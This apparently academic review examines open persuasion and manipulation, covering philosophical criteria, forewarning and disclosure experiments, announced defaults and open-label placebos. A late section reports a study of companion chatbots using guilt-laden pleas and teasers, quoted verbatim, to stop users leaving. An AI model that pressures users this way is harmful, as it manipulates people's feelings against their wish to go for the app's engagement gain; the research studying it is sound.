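Kamenica and Gentzkow write of a persuader whose aim is "manipulating her action for his own benefit". Economists use the word loosely, though, and most of the philosophers' criteria don't fit this prosecutor. He hides nothing, so those who think manipulation must be hidden would say he doesn't manipulate the judge. Noggle would have trouble finding a mistake that the prosecutor caused, because the judge's belief is exactly as strong as the evidence warrants. The prosecutor could also state his purpose in open court and get the same 60 convictions, so he passes Bělohrad's test of whether a persuader can be explicit about what he intends.

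By Klenk's criterion, however, this is manipulation, because the prosecutor doesn't care whether his investigation reveals a reason to convict and passes over a better investigation because it would free more people. Renzo's view could support either answer. The prosecutor makes it harder for the judge to respond to the strongest reason for acquitting 30 people, which is that they didn't do it. But he does this by not finding something out, and failing to help someone reason well is usually different from interfering with her reasoning.

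It seems more natural to say that the prosecutor abuses his control over the investigation, and that he wrongs the 30 innocent defendants most. The judge can complain that he could have told her more, but not that he misled her or that she didn't know what he was doing.

### Leaving out facts that might mislead

Unlike the prosecutor, who doesn't care whether his defendants are guilty, many persuaders believe what they argue for and leave out evidence because they fear the audience would otherwise get it wrong. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) calls this "rational manipulation" and argues that it is normally wrong.

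His example is a discussion about abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows certain true facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position, and she thinks that it would be an error for him to take them that way. So she avoids mentioning them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant. Breakey counts this as rational manipulation because it meets five conditions:

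1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and that reason supports it.
3. She knows of something true that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The doctor who wants a reluctant patient to take a drug could easily do the same. If she explains the benefits and the common side effects, but leaves out a very rare one because she knows it would frighten him far more than the risk warrants, she meets at least the first four conditions. Breakey thinks a doctor may well meet the fifth too. Patients expect her to concentrate on medicine, but they also expect her to obtain informed consent, which means raising whatever they would consider relevant.

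Breakey's objections are about autonomy. Bob hasn't agreed to have a discussion in which Anna filters the facts, and she couldn't ask him to agree without spoiling the effect. She also treats him as someone who can't be trusted to weigh evidence, and she takes over a decision that is his to make. Her approach has practical drawbacks too. Bob may give up his new belief as soon as he comes across the missing facts, and he will probably trust Anna less afterwards. Anna might also be wrong about abortion, and she has lost a chance to find out.

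A result from Kartik and colleagues gives some support to the charge of disrespect. They show that when two people start from different opinions, each should expect more informative evidence to bring the other closer to his own view, on average. So if Anna is confident that she is right and thinks Bob reasons as well as she does, she should expect to gain from a habit of telling him everything. The result doesn't apply to an individual fact that she already knows is awkward for her case. But if she habitually leaves such facts out, she probably has a low opinion of either Bob's reasoning or her own case.

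Breakey includes the fifth condition because he accepts that people who argue for a living are supposed to be selective. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to bring up the evidence against her client. He cites B. J. Diggs, who observed in 1964 that some people have a positive duty to persuade. Politicians and salespeople are not allowed to lie, but others expect them to present only what supports their side. An audience that knows this can look for information elsewhere or decline to listen. Breakey also excuses persuaders who leave something out for lack of time, or who merely give their best arguments the most prominent place.

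On this account the dishwasher salesman is not a rational manipulator, because the customer knows that he works on commission. He may not meet the second condition either, if he has no opinion about the dishwasher. His behaviour could still be wrong, since Breakey says that an argument can be wrong without meeting all his conditions for rational manipulation. The case changes if the salesman is the customer's best friend. Breakey uses the example of a friend who sells cars to show how expectations can conflict, because the buyer may assume that friendship comes before commission. Newspaper columnists are another unclear case. Readers know their politics, but columnists have no duty to defend one side, and some discuss the evidence against their own views.

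In his fifth condition, Breakey clears a persuader once the audience has good reason to expect that the persuader will leave things out. This conflicts with the arithmetic, because an audience can expect omissions and still not know whether three heads came from five flips or from twenty. Breakey would say that the audience can go and find out. That is reasonable advice for the dishwasher customer, who can look up other reviews on her phone, but it is less help to the judge, who sees only what the prosecutor's investigation turns up.

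By Breakey's standard, the chatbot's opening notice gives the voter fair warning. She can look up the case for No in a few minutes if she thinks of it, but she still won't know how many arguments the chatbot left out.

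## How trust and suspicion change persuasion between people

Breakey excuses a persuader whose audience has good reason to expect a one-sided case. That is reasonable only if such an audience can protect itself. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' game knew what the senders wanted but still protected themselves poorly, because they read too little into the senders' silence. But that game was only about missing information, whereas most persuaders also use arguments, charm and personal assurances. In the early 1960s, psychologists began testing whether these work less well when the audience knows the persuader's intent. They usually do, but the difference ranges from very large to nothing, and some persuaders do better after admitting what they want.

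### What suspicion might do

If the salesman begins by telling the customer that he wants her to buy the dishwasher, she may start looking for objections, for instance that none of the six owners mentions the noise. Psychologists call this counterarguing. It takes effort, so she is more likely to do it if the purchase matters to her and nothing distracts her.

She may also resent the pressure. According to the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose try to reassert it, and an easy way to do that is to refuse. She can react this way without thinking about dishwashers, so she might turn down one that she had been planning to buy.

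Or she may simply discount the source, which means giving the salesman's word less weight because of his commission.

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a broader account, the persuasion knowledge model. Persuasion knowledge is the set of beliefs people develop over their lives about persuaders and their tactics. They use it to cope when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and this recognition can change how they interpret the persuader's behaviour. For example, a customer may think a salesman is being friendly when he asks about her children, then see the question as a sales tactic once she realises he asks everyone. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* that coping doesn't have to mean resisting. A customer who knows a lot about salesmen may decide that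 this one is worth listening to. The model alone therefore doesn't predict that people will be harder to persuade once they know someone is trying to persuade them.

### Overheard conversations and forewarned audiences

In an experiment that Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger published in 1962, Stanford students toured a psychology laboratory and listened in on what they thought were graduate students talking in another room. They were really hearing a six-minute recording, in which the speakers called it a misconception that smoking causes lung cancer, described studies that didn't exist, and suggested that smoking might even do people good by relieving tension. Half of the listeners believed that the speakers knew they were there, while the rest thought they were eavesdropping. A week later, a different experimenter gave one of their classes what looked like an official medical survey, with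 four questions about smoking and cancer. The students who thought they had been eavesdropping had moved further towards the speakers' view.

Everyone heard the same words, so the difference must come from what the listeners believed about the speakers. People who don't know that anyone is listening can't be trying to persuade the listener, so what they say is evidence of what they think, more like Grice's photograph than his drawing. The other listeners knew only that the graduate students might have chosen their words for an audience. Nobody told them that the students wanted to convince them of anything, so the experiment tested a fairly mild suspicion.

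Forewarning is a more direct test. The audience learns, before it gets a message, that someone intends to persuade it or which side the message will take. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran a well-known experiment of this kind in 1979, in which college students heard a case for an unwelcome change in university policy. Some believed that the change would take effect immediately, others that it was a long way off. According to Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, a warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations in the students who expected the change immediately, but by only 0.17 in the others, which could easily be chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions in a group are spread. A difference of 1.32 means that the average warned student was less persuaded than about nine in ten of those who had no warning.)

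Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. The table gives their averages for experiments that measured opinions after the message. A minus sign means the warning made people harder to persuade.

| Experiments | Number | Effect of the warning, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison of warned and unwarned audiences | 17 | −0.38 |
| Topic matters to the audience | 6 | −0.92 |
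| Topic matters little to the audience | 6 | −0.01 |
| Audience writes down its thoughts after the warning | 3 | −0.64 |
| A task distracts the audience after the warning | 3 | +0.20 (may be chance) |

The main average is moderate, meaning that the typical warned person was less persuaded than about 65 per cent of the people who heard the same message without a warning. On average, warnings reduced persuasion much more on topics that people care about than on topics that they don't. The figure of −0.92 for topics that people care about probably exaggerates this difference, because two experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 1992 found enormous effects. Without them, the average for those topics is about −0.6. In one of the other four experiments the pattern was reversed, and a warning made more difference to a message about annual chest X-rays than to one about the election of a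 disliked politician.

The results also fit counterarguing better than reactance as an explanation of why warned people resist. A warning made no clear difference when people had to do an unrelated task before the message, and it seemed to have more effect when they wrote down their thoughts. Both results are what one would expect if people resist by counterarguing. Reactance should be strongest when people are told outright that someone means to change their minds, but warnings that mentioned only this intent (−0.45) worked about as well as warnings that gave only the topic and the speaker's position (−0.42). People may still feel reactance. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, those who learned of the persuasive intent were more concerned that someone might manipulate their opinions, at least until they received the message. But Wood and Quinn doubt that this feeling explains why they resist.

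Messages still had some effect on warned audiences. In seven comparisons, people who got both a warning and a message ended up, on average, 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than people who got neither. The results varied so much that this might not hold in other settings.

### Giving in before the argument starts

Wood and Quinn also combined 20 experiments that measured opinions after the warning but before any message. People had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the view the speaker was going to defend. They moved 0.71 standard deviations when they expected an expert and not at all when they expected someone like themselves. When the experimenters told them the message was cancelled, the shift almost disappeared.

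Wood and Quinn prefer an explanation that goes back to William McGuire and Susan Millman, who suggested in 1965 that people dislike thinking of themselves as gullible. Someone who expects an expert to persuade her can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance, because she can then tell herself she already agreed. If she had taken the expert's opinion as evidence, the cancellation should have made no difference, because the expert would still hold that opinion.

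On topics with immediate consequences for them, people instead became more opposed before hearing the message (−0.31, from three experiments). A warning can therefore make people more or less opposed, depending on whether they mainly want to defend their opinion or their self-image.

### When admitting the aim helps

Judson Mills and Elliot Aronson found in 1965 that people can be more persuasive when they admit they want to persuade. In their experiment, the same woman spoke to students, looking attractive on some occasions and unattractive on others. Sometimes she said openly that she wanted to influence their opinions. Saying so made her more persuasive when she looked attractive, but not when she looked unattractive.

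In a more recent experiment, Messner, Reinhard and Sporer (2008), in *Compliance through direct persuasive appeals*, found that more people followed an attractive speaker's recommendation when she was open about wanting to change their behaviour, but openness had the opposite effect for an unattractive speaker. Their explanation is that people are slower to suspect someone attractive of selfish motives. Another possible explanation is that people enjoy pleasing someone they like, and can do so more easily once they know what she wants.

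These results conflict with the forewarning experiments less than they seem to. Wood and Quinn left Mills and Aronson's experiment out of their analysis because the warning came after the appeal, too late for the students to prepare objections. The topic may matter too. Chaiken (1980) found that a speaker's likability changed people's opinions only when little was at stake for them. An attractive speaker might be much less persuasive if she admitted her aim before arguing for an exam that her listeners would have to sit.

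Expertise doesn't seem to give a persuader the same advantage. In Wood and Quinn's analysis, warned audiences resisted an expert's message about as much as a peer's.

The colleague who praises the office worker on Fridays has an advantage because she likes him, or at least likes the compliment, and one report is a small matter. The father has a harder task because his daughter cares about her plans and has had years to think of answers to him. If she gives in anyway, the forewarning experiments do little to explain why, since they tested persuasion by argument, not by guilt.

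### Advisers who declare an interest

The salesman's commission is a conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to tell the customer about it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. The idea is that people who know about the conflict will correct for it.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate how much money was in a jar of coins without getting a good look at it. Advisers who had seen the jar more closely suggested estimates. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. In some cases, participants knew that their adviser would earn more from a high estimate.

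Participants who knew about the conflict of interest still didn't discount the biased advice enough. Advisers also gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict. Cain and colleagues think that some advisers felt entitled to exaggerate once participants had fair warning, and that some exaggerated because they expected participants to discount their advice.

People can become more suspicious of advice and still end up worse off. In an invented example, a participant estimates how much money is in a jar that holds $20. If her adviser doesn't disclose his interest and suggests $25, she takes off $2 to be safe and guesses $23, which is $3 too high. If he discloses it and suggests $30, she takes off $5 and guesses $25, which is $5 too high. Had he still suggested $25, taking off $5 would have given her the right answer.

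People may also find it awkward to act on their suspicion. Sunita Sah and colleagues found in 2013 that disclosing a conflict of interest can lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure on them to follow it. A patient whose doctor mentions owning shares in the clinic can hardly go elsewhere without seeming to accuse the doctor of greed. Hinchman's point that refusing to take someone's word can slight them applies here too. Patients often don't ask for a second opinion because they fear offending their doctor.

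Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that we can often learn little about real life from these experiments, because disclosure works best in the laboratory when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think conflicts of interest remain dangerous in medicine even after disclosure. A surgeon who earns more by operating may sincerely believe the operation is best, and a patient who looks for signs of dishonesty won't find any. Cain and Banker are defending a conclusion Cain helped to establish, but the dishwasher salesman's case supports them. He shows genuine reviews and never says anything false, so telling the customer about his commission won't help her catch him in a lie.

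### Whether people notice, and when they find out

Advertisers often pay to have a product appear in a blog, a film or a newspaper article. A label disclosing this reveals a motive that the audience might otherwise miss. Eisend and colleagues combined 61 papers on such labels and reported the effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The labels helped people understand that someone was trying to persuade them (0.26). They also made the content or its source less credible (−0.13) and attitudes to the brand slightly worse (−0.11). They had no detectable effect on what people said they would do, such as buy the product (−0.02).

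A correlation of −0.11 corresponds to roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or a little over half the average effect of a forewarning. When labels work, they seem to work much as forewarnings do. In *Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs*, van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments, with 118 and 134 people, that those who recognised the persuasion attempt resisted it by counterarguing and by feeling annoyed or otherwise negative about it.

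The average is weak partly because many people never notice the label, whereas a forewarning in a laboratory is much harder to miss. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and concluded that awareness of disclosures is rather low.

A label can also repeat what people already know. In *This Post Is Sponsored* (2017), Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa found that a label on a Facebook post led people to use their persuasion knowledge only when the post came from a celebrity rather than the brand itself. People presumably know without a label that a coffee company wants to sell coffee. For the same reason, the daughter would learn nothing from a notice that her father was about to make her feel guilty.

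Timing also matters. In Eisend and colleagues' analysis, labels did the most harm to the brand and to credibility when people saw them after the content, even though earlier labels gave people more chance to prepare. Some of these differences were only marginally significant. A late label can make people feel tricked, so that an article they enjoyed now looks like an advertisement. But finding out late doesn't always cause resentment, since the attractive speaker in Mills and Aronson's experiment also revealed her aim late and gained by it.

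People may also stop thinking about a notice that comes early. In three of Wood and Quinn's experiments, people filled in a short questionnaire after the warning and waited five to ten minutes in all for the message. The warning then had almost no effect (0.05). Jongepier and Klenk describe runners who similarly forget what their smartwatch is for. The voter reads the chatbot's notice before she types anything, and she may have stopped thinking about it by the time she gets to the traffic figures.

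### Announcing a default

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as a box already ticked on a form. If Bovens is right, a government that announces such nudges will usually make them less effective.

*Warning: You are about to be nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this on choices about end-of-life medical care. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. (The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) They filled in a practice advance directive, a document in which people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. Half of the forms had the options favouring comfort already ticked, and the other half had the options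 favouring prolonging life ticked. Some participants learned about this before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. The table shows how many chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and tube feeding.

| Ticked box | Learned afterwards | Learned beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Prolonging life | 30.2% | 41.2% |
| Difference | 16.7 points | 9.5 points |

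The notice reduced the influence of the default by a little over 40 per cent. With the notice, the default still had a statistically significant effect on the average across treatments and on dialysis, but not on any of the other four treatments individually. Participants who had learned about the default afterwards then filled in a second form with no ticked boxes, and a difference of 11 points remained.

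This is surprising because the notice gave people a good reason to ignore the default. It said that other participants' forms had the opposite boxes ticked, which showed that the ticks weren't a doctor's recommendation. Some people may not have had a firm view about dialysis and accepted the ticked option. They did have firm views about the overall aim of their care, and neither the default nor the notice affected their answers about that.

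The notice may also have made people think harder. In both groups, the share who left the decisions about treatment to someone else fell from over 28 per cent to about 21 or 22 per cent. Loewenstein and colleagues don't make much of this, but it suggests that people weren't just pushing back against the default. Similarly, in a study of 343 people, Chew (2023) found that learning about a default that went against their own preferences provoked reactance, which made them more interested in finding out how to record their wishes for future care. Critics of nudges would presumably welcome reactance that leads people to take charge of the decision.

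Both studies examined hypothetical or preliminary choices, and Loewenstein and colleagues' participants were unusually well educated. The results also provide little evidence about nudges that don't use defaults. But for defaults, at least, Bovens's worry looks exaggerated, and so does the hope that people can resist an influence as soon as they know about it.

### Resisting is not the same as judging well

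Most of these experiments measure how much people change their views, and people who change them less haven't necessarily judged better. The recording about smoking was false, so the students who thought the speakers knew they were listening were right to be less persuaded. The same reaction would have been a mistake if the recording had been of two doctors explaining that smoking does cause cancer.

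Suppose a persuader flips a coin in private and shows an audience three heads. The audience would be wrong to take these results at face value, but also wrong to ignore them just because the persuader obviously wants people to believe the coin favors heads. A forewarning experiment would count ignoring them as a success for the warning.

Wood and Quinn's results suggest that a warned audience may reject strong arguments about as readily as weak ones. If warnings made people more discerning, they should reduce the effect of weak arguments more. Wood and Quinn found no significant difference, though they had too few studies to rule one out.

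In two experiments, people who wrote down their thoughts after a warning ended up further from the speaker's view than people who had heard neither the warning nor the message. People with a stake in the topic became more opposed before the message arrived, when they knew only that someone was going to argue with them. It seems more likely that the warning led them to look for reasons to keep their opinion than that they were reacting to a weak case. A case weaker than they had expected could reasonably move people away from the speaker's view, since a poor case from someone who is trying hard suggests that there isn't a better one, but it can't explain a change that came before they heard it.

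The jars of coins are more informative because they have a right answer. Participants there were too trusting, even after disclosure. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that putting unbiased advice next to the biased advice remedied this. People could then compare the two and see roughly how large the bias was, rather than knowing only that there might be one. A link to the arguments for No might likewise help the voter more than a sterner notice from the chatbot, and she could use it without deciding how suspicious to be.

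## Openly changing someone's mood, and whether consent makes it acceptable

A link to more arguments wouldn't help the daughter who feels guilty about her New Year plans, because she already has all the facts. Feelings do respond to reasons. For example, someone afraid of a barking dog usually calms down when she sees the fence. But feelings also respond to causes that aren't reasons, such as music, wine or a tone of voice. These can affect someone who knows all about them, much as Grice's listener blushes at a grunt he fully understands.

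### When a feeling fits

Suppose Nora has had a bad week, and three people change how she feels without hiding what they are doing. Her sister calls to say that their mother's scan was clear, which is true. A friend offers to put on some cheerful music, and Nora says yes. Her aunt, whom she forgot to thank for a jar of jam, mentions it three times in one phone call and says she supposes young people are too busy these days. Nora feels terrible about forgetting all evening.

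An emotion fits when the situation is the way the emotion makes it seem. Fear fits danger, and guilt fits having done something wrong. The amount matters too, so a twinge of guilt about the jam would be fair, but an evening of misery would be out of proportion. Fit is separate from whether a feeling is pleasant or useful. A climber's terror may fit his situation exactly and still make him more likely to fall.

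Nora's relief about the scan fits the facts, but most of her guilt doesn't. Her cheerfulness is harder to assess because it isn't about anything. Noggle's idea is that a manipulator makes someone's emotions fall short of an ideal. This works for guilt and fear, but it is hard to say what the ideal would be for a cheerful mood. The mood can still affect her judgement. If the friend put the music on because he was about to ask for a loan, he would be using her good mood to get an answer that the facts might not support, when she had agreed only to the music.

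Knowing the aim also helps Nora more in some cases than in others. If she thought her sister would report a clear scan whatever the doctors had found, she would stop believing the news and no longer feel relieved. Knowing why her friend chose the music changes almost nothing. Knowing what her aunt is trying to do gives her a good reason to reject the guilt, but she may still feel it.

### Pills that patients know are inert

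An open-label placebo is a pill or spray that people take knowing it has no active ingredient. In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010) tested one on 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, a condition that causes abdominal pain. Before patients were assigned to groups, a doctor or nurse told each of them that the pills were inert, like sugar pills. The doctor or nurse also spent about fifteen minutes explaining that the placebo effect is powerful and that the body can respond automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell. They said that a positive attitude would help but wasn't necessary, and that patients did need to take the pills faithfully. Then 37 patients got a bottle labelled "placebo pills", while the other 43 got no pills but similar friendly attention.

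After three weeks, 59 per cent of the patients given pills reported adequate relief, against 35 per cent of the others. On a seven-point scale of improvement, where 4 means no change, the averages were 5.0 and 3.9, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations. The patients seem to have understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who said what they thought was in the pills, 16 wrote sugar, flour or calcium, six wrote "nothing", and only one suspected a test medication. But the trial was small, and the researchers had advertised it as "a novel mind-body management study", which may have attracted patients who already believed in mind-body treatments.

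Many similar trials followed. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 of them, with 4,648 participants. The table gives the average benefit.

| Trials | Number of comparisons | Benefit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 0.35 |
| People report how they feel | 55 | 0.39 |
| Researchers measure something objective | 17 | 0.09 (may be chance) |
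| Participants are patients | 24 | 0.47 |
| Participants are generally healthy | 39 | 0.29 |
| Explanation encourages people to expect a benefit | 55 | 0.38 |
| Explanation does not | 8 | 0.11 (may be chance) |

The overall benefit of open-label placebos is about as large as the average effect of a forewarning. The estimate for patients has fallen as trials have accumulated. *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials* (von Wernsdorff, Loef and colleagues, 2021) had put it at 0.72, based on only eleven trials.

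The biggest problem with these trials is blinding. In an ordinary drug trial, patients don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo, so both groups have much the same hopes and the same wish to please the doctor. That is impossible here, because knowing that one has taken a placebo is part of the treatment. Patients with a bottle of pills may say they feel better because the friendly doctor obviously hopes so. Patients without one may be disappointed and rate their symptoms as worse. (In Kaptchuk and colleagues' trial, nine of the 38 untreated patients who answered a question about this admitted to some disappointment.)

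Fendel and colleagues had to relax the standard checklist for bias, which would otherwise have put every trial in the worst category. They argued that nobody can separate the effect of knowing which group one is in from the placebo effect. Their reason is sensible, but we still don't know whether people felt better or only said they did. The weak result for objective measures doesn't settle this, because a placebo might make someone feel better without making a wound heal faster, for example.

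Guevarra, Moser and colleagues (2020), in *Placebos without deception reduce self-report and neural measures of emotional distress*, looked for a sign of distress that people can't easily fake. In their first experiment, 62 students inhaled a saltwater spray and then rated how they felt about a series of pictures, most of them distressing. The experimenters told some students that the spray was a placebo, which would reduce their distress if they believed it would. They misled only the control group, telling them that the spray would make physiological readings clearer. The placebo group reported one standard deviation less distress at the unpleasant pictures than the control group.

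In the second experiment, the researchers used scalp electrodes on 198 women to measure the late positive potential, a brain response that reflects how people process emotional pictures. From about two seconds after a picture appeared, this response was smaller in the placebo group, which politeness is unlikely to explain. But the response was smaller for neutral pictures too, whereas in the first experiment the placebo changed people's ratings only of the distressing ones, so the ratings and the brain response may reflect different things.

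A placebo can also weaken a warranted feeling, such as guilt about wronging someone. Sezer, Locher and Gaab (2022), in *Deceptive and open-label placebo effects in experimentally induced guilt*, asked 109 healthy people to write for ten minutes about a time they had wronged someone close to them that still troubled them. Some participants then took a pill that they knew was a placebo. Others took the same pill believing it was a calming plant extract, and the rest read travel magazines. Later, everyone closed their eyes and thought about the event again. Guilt rose about half a standard deviation less in the two placebo groups than in the group that read magazines.

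The open placebo did about as well as the deceptive one, but this is weaker evidence for openness than it seems. The experiment was too small to show that the two were equally good. People who were told about the plant extract also expected less relief than people who knew they had a placebo, possibly because they didn't believe the story. Sezer and colleagues mention other experiments, on nausea and on sadness in depressed patients, in which deception worked better.

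### Treatment or open manipulation

Cohen understandably calls open-label placebos manipulation. An inert pill gives nobody a reason to feel less pain, so the doctor is influencing the patient with something other than a reason, which is close to what Gorin's fourth condition describes.

But an anaesthetic isn't a reason to feel less pain either, and nobody thinks an anaesthetist manipulates her patients. On the rival reading, a doctor who openly prescribes a placebo is simply treating a patient who came for relief and agreed to the method.

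Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, describes people who do something similar to themselves. A dieter puts the carrots at the front of his fridge because he knows he grabs whatever is nearest. He had a good reason for arranging the fridge that way, even though he isn't acting on a good reason when he later takes a carrot. Bovens compares this to a man who squeezes a stone in his pocket for luck. The stone brings no luck, but squeezing it before an interview may be rational if he needs the confidence. A patient who takes an inert pill because she expects to feel better is in much the same position.

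This reading depends on an honest explanation, and the explanation itself may produce part of the effect. In Fendel and colleagues' analysis, placebos had a clear effect only in trials where someone encouraged people to expect one, although the difference between these trials and the others could be due to chance. Kaptchuk and colleagues told their patients that "rigorous clinical testing" had shown that placebo pills produce self-healing. Yet they believed that their own trial was the first to compare an openly given placebo with no treatment, so most of that testing presumably involved people who didn't know they were taking one. A patient could easily have concluded that tests had proved the benefit of knowingly taking a placebo. If she did, the remark came close to being a palter, though later trials have made it more accurate.

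If the explanation is accurate, the case is better read as treatment than as manipulation. Cohen then loses one example of openly announced manipulation, but he still has the example of Delilah's robe. The trials remain relevant to other kinds of open influence because they suggest that an influence on people's feelings can work even when they know its aim and method.

### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

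Patients ask for relief, but few people ask a chatbot to make them feel bad about leaving. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, they had a language model play the user for four messages and then sent a goodbye.

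In five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. The share ranged from 59 per cent for PolyBuzz to 14 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers mental health support, produced no such replies. Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so their owners gain when people stay longer. The audit can't show whether anyone at the companies planned the replies.

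The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes, sent a goodbye, received one of six replies, and could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and its reply, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Wish to stop using the app |
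|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |

Every kind of pressure kept people longer than a neutral reply. But the guilt-inducing plea kept them only 26 seconds longer on average, and they may have spent much of that time trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered one of the five pressuring replies. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. The neutral reply was a friendly goodbye that needed no answer, so the pressured users may have stayed longer partly because people tend to answer questions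 and pleas.

The participants' own ratings suggest that anger and curiosity made them write more. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase. Some people pushed back when the pressure was blatant. About a third of those who answered the reply about grabbing their arm objected to it, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another person offered to come back after eight that evening. A fifth of those who answered the plea objected, including one who wrote cheerfully that the chatbot was now going to stop existing. But more than half were polite, as if they didn't want to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

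The reply that promised one more thing kept people longest and annoyed them least. People who read it rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they were no keener to give up the app. Its aim is also less obvious than that of a plea, which openly asks the user to stay. The promise seems to offer her something, and she has to stay to find out whether it does.

These results are limited evidence about guilt in long relationships. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to matter less between strangers, and their participants had talked to the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. A further experiment with 1,160 people found no difference between five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations, but it tested only the line about one more thing. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year might react more like the daughter. Even then, guilt would be warranted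 only if leaving wronged somebody, and closing an app at bedtime doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

Other research on AI systems doesn't fill this gap if it defines manipulation as hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), for instance, studied how 1,035 people's beliefs changed after conversations with chatbots, many of which had incentives hidden from users. The study can't show how people cope with pressure they notice.

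### Announcing an influence

Some defenders of nudges think openness does a lot to justify them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government may not use a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. They also object to some influences as "invisible and thus impossible to monitor" (quoted in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*).

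Schmidt reports in *Power to nudge* that critics think nudges are harder for citizens to control than taxes and mandates because they are less conspicuous. The principle addresses this worry because, if officials have to defend their nudges in public, journalists can question them and the public can vote them out.

A government can satisfy the principle without telling anyone at the moment of choice. Bovens therefore distinguishes two kinds of transparency. *Transparency and nudging* explains them as disclosing that one uses nudges in general and making each nudge visible when people meet it. For the first kind, a school might announce on its website that it arranges the cafeteria to encourage healthy eating. For the second, it might put a sign on the fruit shelf. A pupil who has read the website may still not notice that today's apples are at eye level for a reason. Bovens asks for something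 in between, that a watchful person should in principle be able to spot each nudge.

The weaker standard would require companion apps only to state in their terms of service that characters may encourage users to stay, while the stronger one would require a label on the plea itself, such as "I need you." *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* suggests what that label should let people work out: who is behind the influence, what it is for and how it works. A user who saw this information beside the plea would probably take it less seriously.

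*Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that a nudge isn't necessarily acceptable just because it meets the publicity principle, and emotional pressure shows one reason why. A government could be willing to defend in public a campaign that makes parents feel guilty about ready meals. A tired mother buying one would still feel guilty, even if she knew who was behind the campaign and why, and she might find the feeling hard to ignore. The publicity principle gives her some say over the campaign as a voter, but it doesn't protect her from the campaign's effect on her while she shops.

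It therefore matters whether people can resist an influence as well as whether they can see it. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. For example, a pupil who really wants cake will walk past the apples without wondering why they are there. The daughter, by contrast, sees everything her father does but struggles to resist it.

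### What consent adds

Someone who knows about an influence may be able to prepare for it, and if it depends on her consent, she can also refuse it beforehand or stop it later. Kaptchuk and colleagues' patients heard about the placebo and gave written consent before they got any pills, and a patient who changed her mind could stop taking them. Nora could have declined the music, and she can ask her friend to turn it off. She never had the chance to decline her aunt's reproaches, and if she had hung up, her aunt would have reproached her for that the next time they spoke.

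The pleas from companion apps are worse in this respect than most open pressure, because they arrive just when someone is trying to leave. A person who downloads such an app agrees to a good deal of emotional influence, and probably wants it, but she hasn't necessarily agreed to a plea every time she says goodnight. Even if the terms of service mentioned the pleas, leaving is how she would withdraw her consent, so pressure to stay weakens the consent that was supposed to make the app's other influence acceptable. The pressure doesn't trap her, and most of the people who answered De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot left soon afterward.

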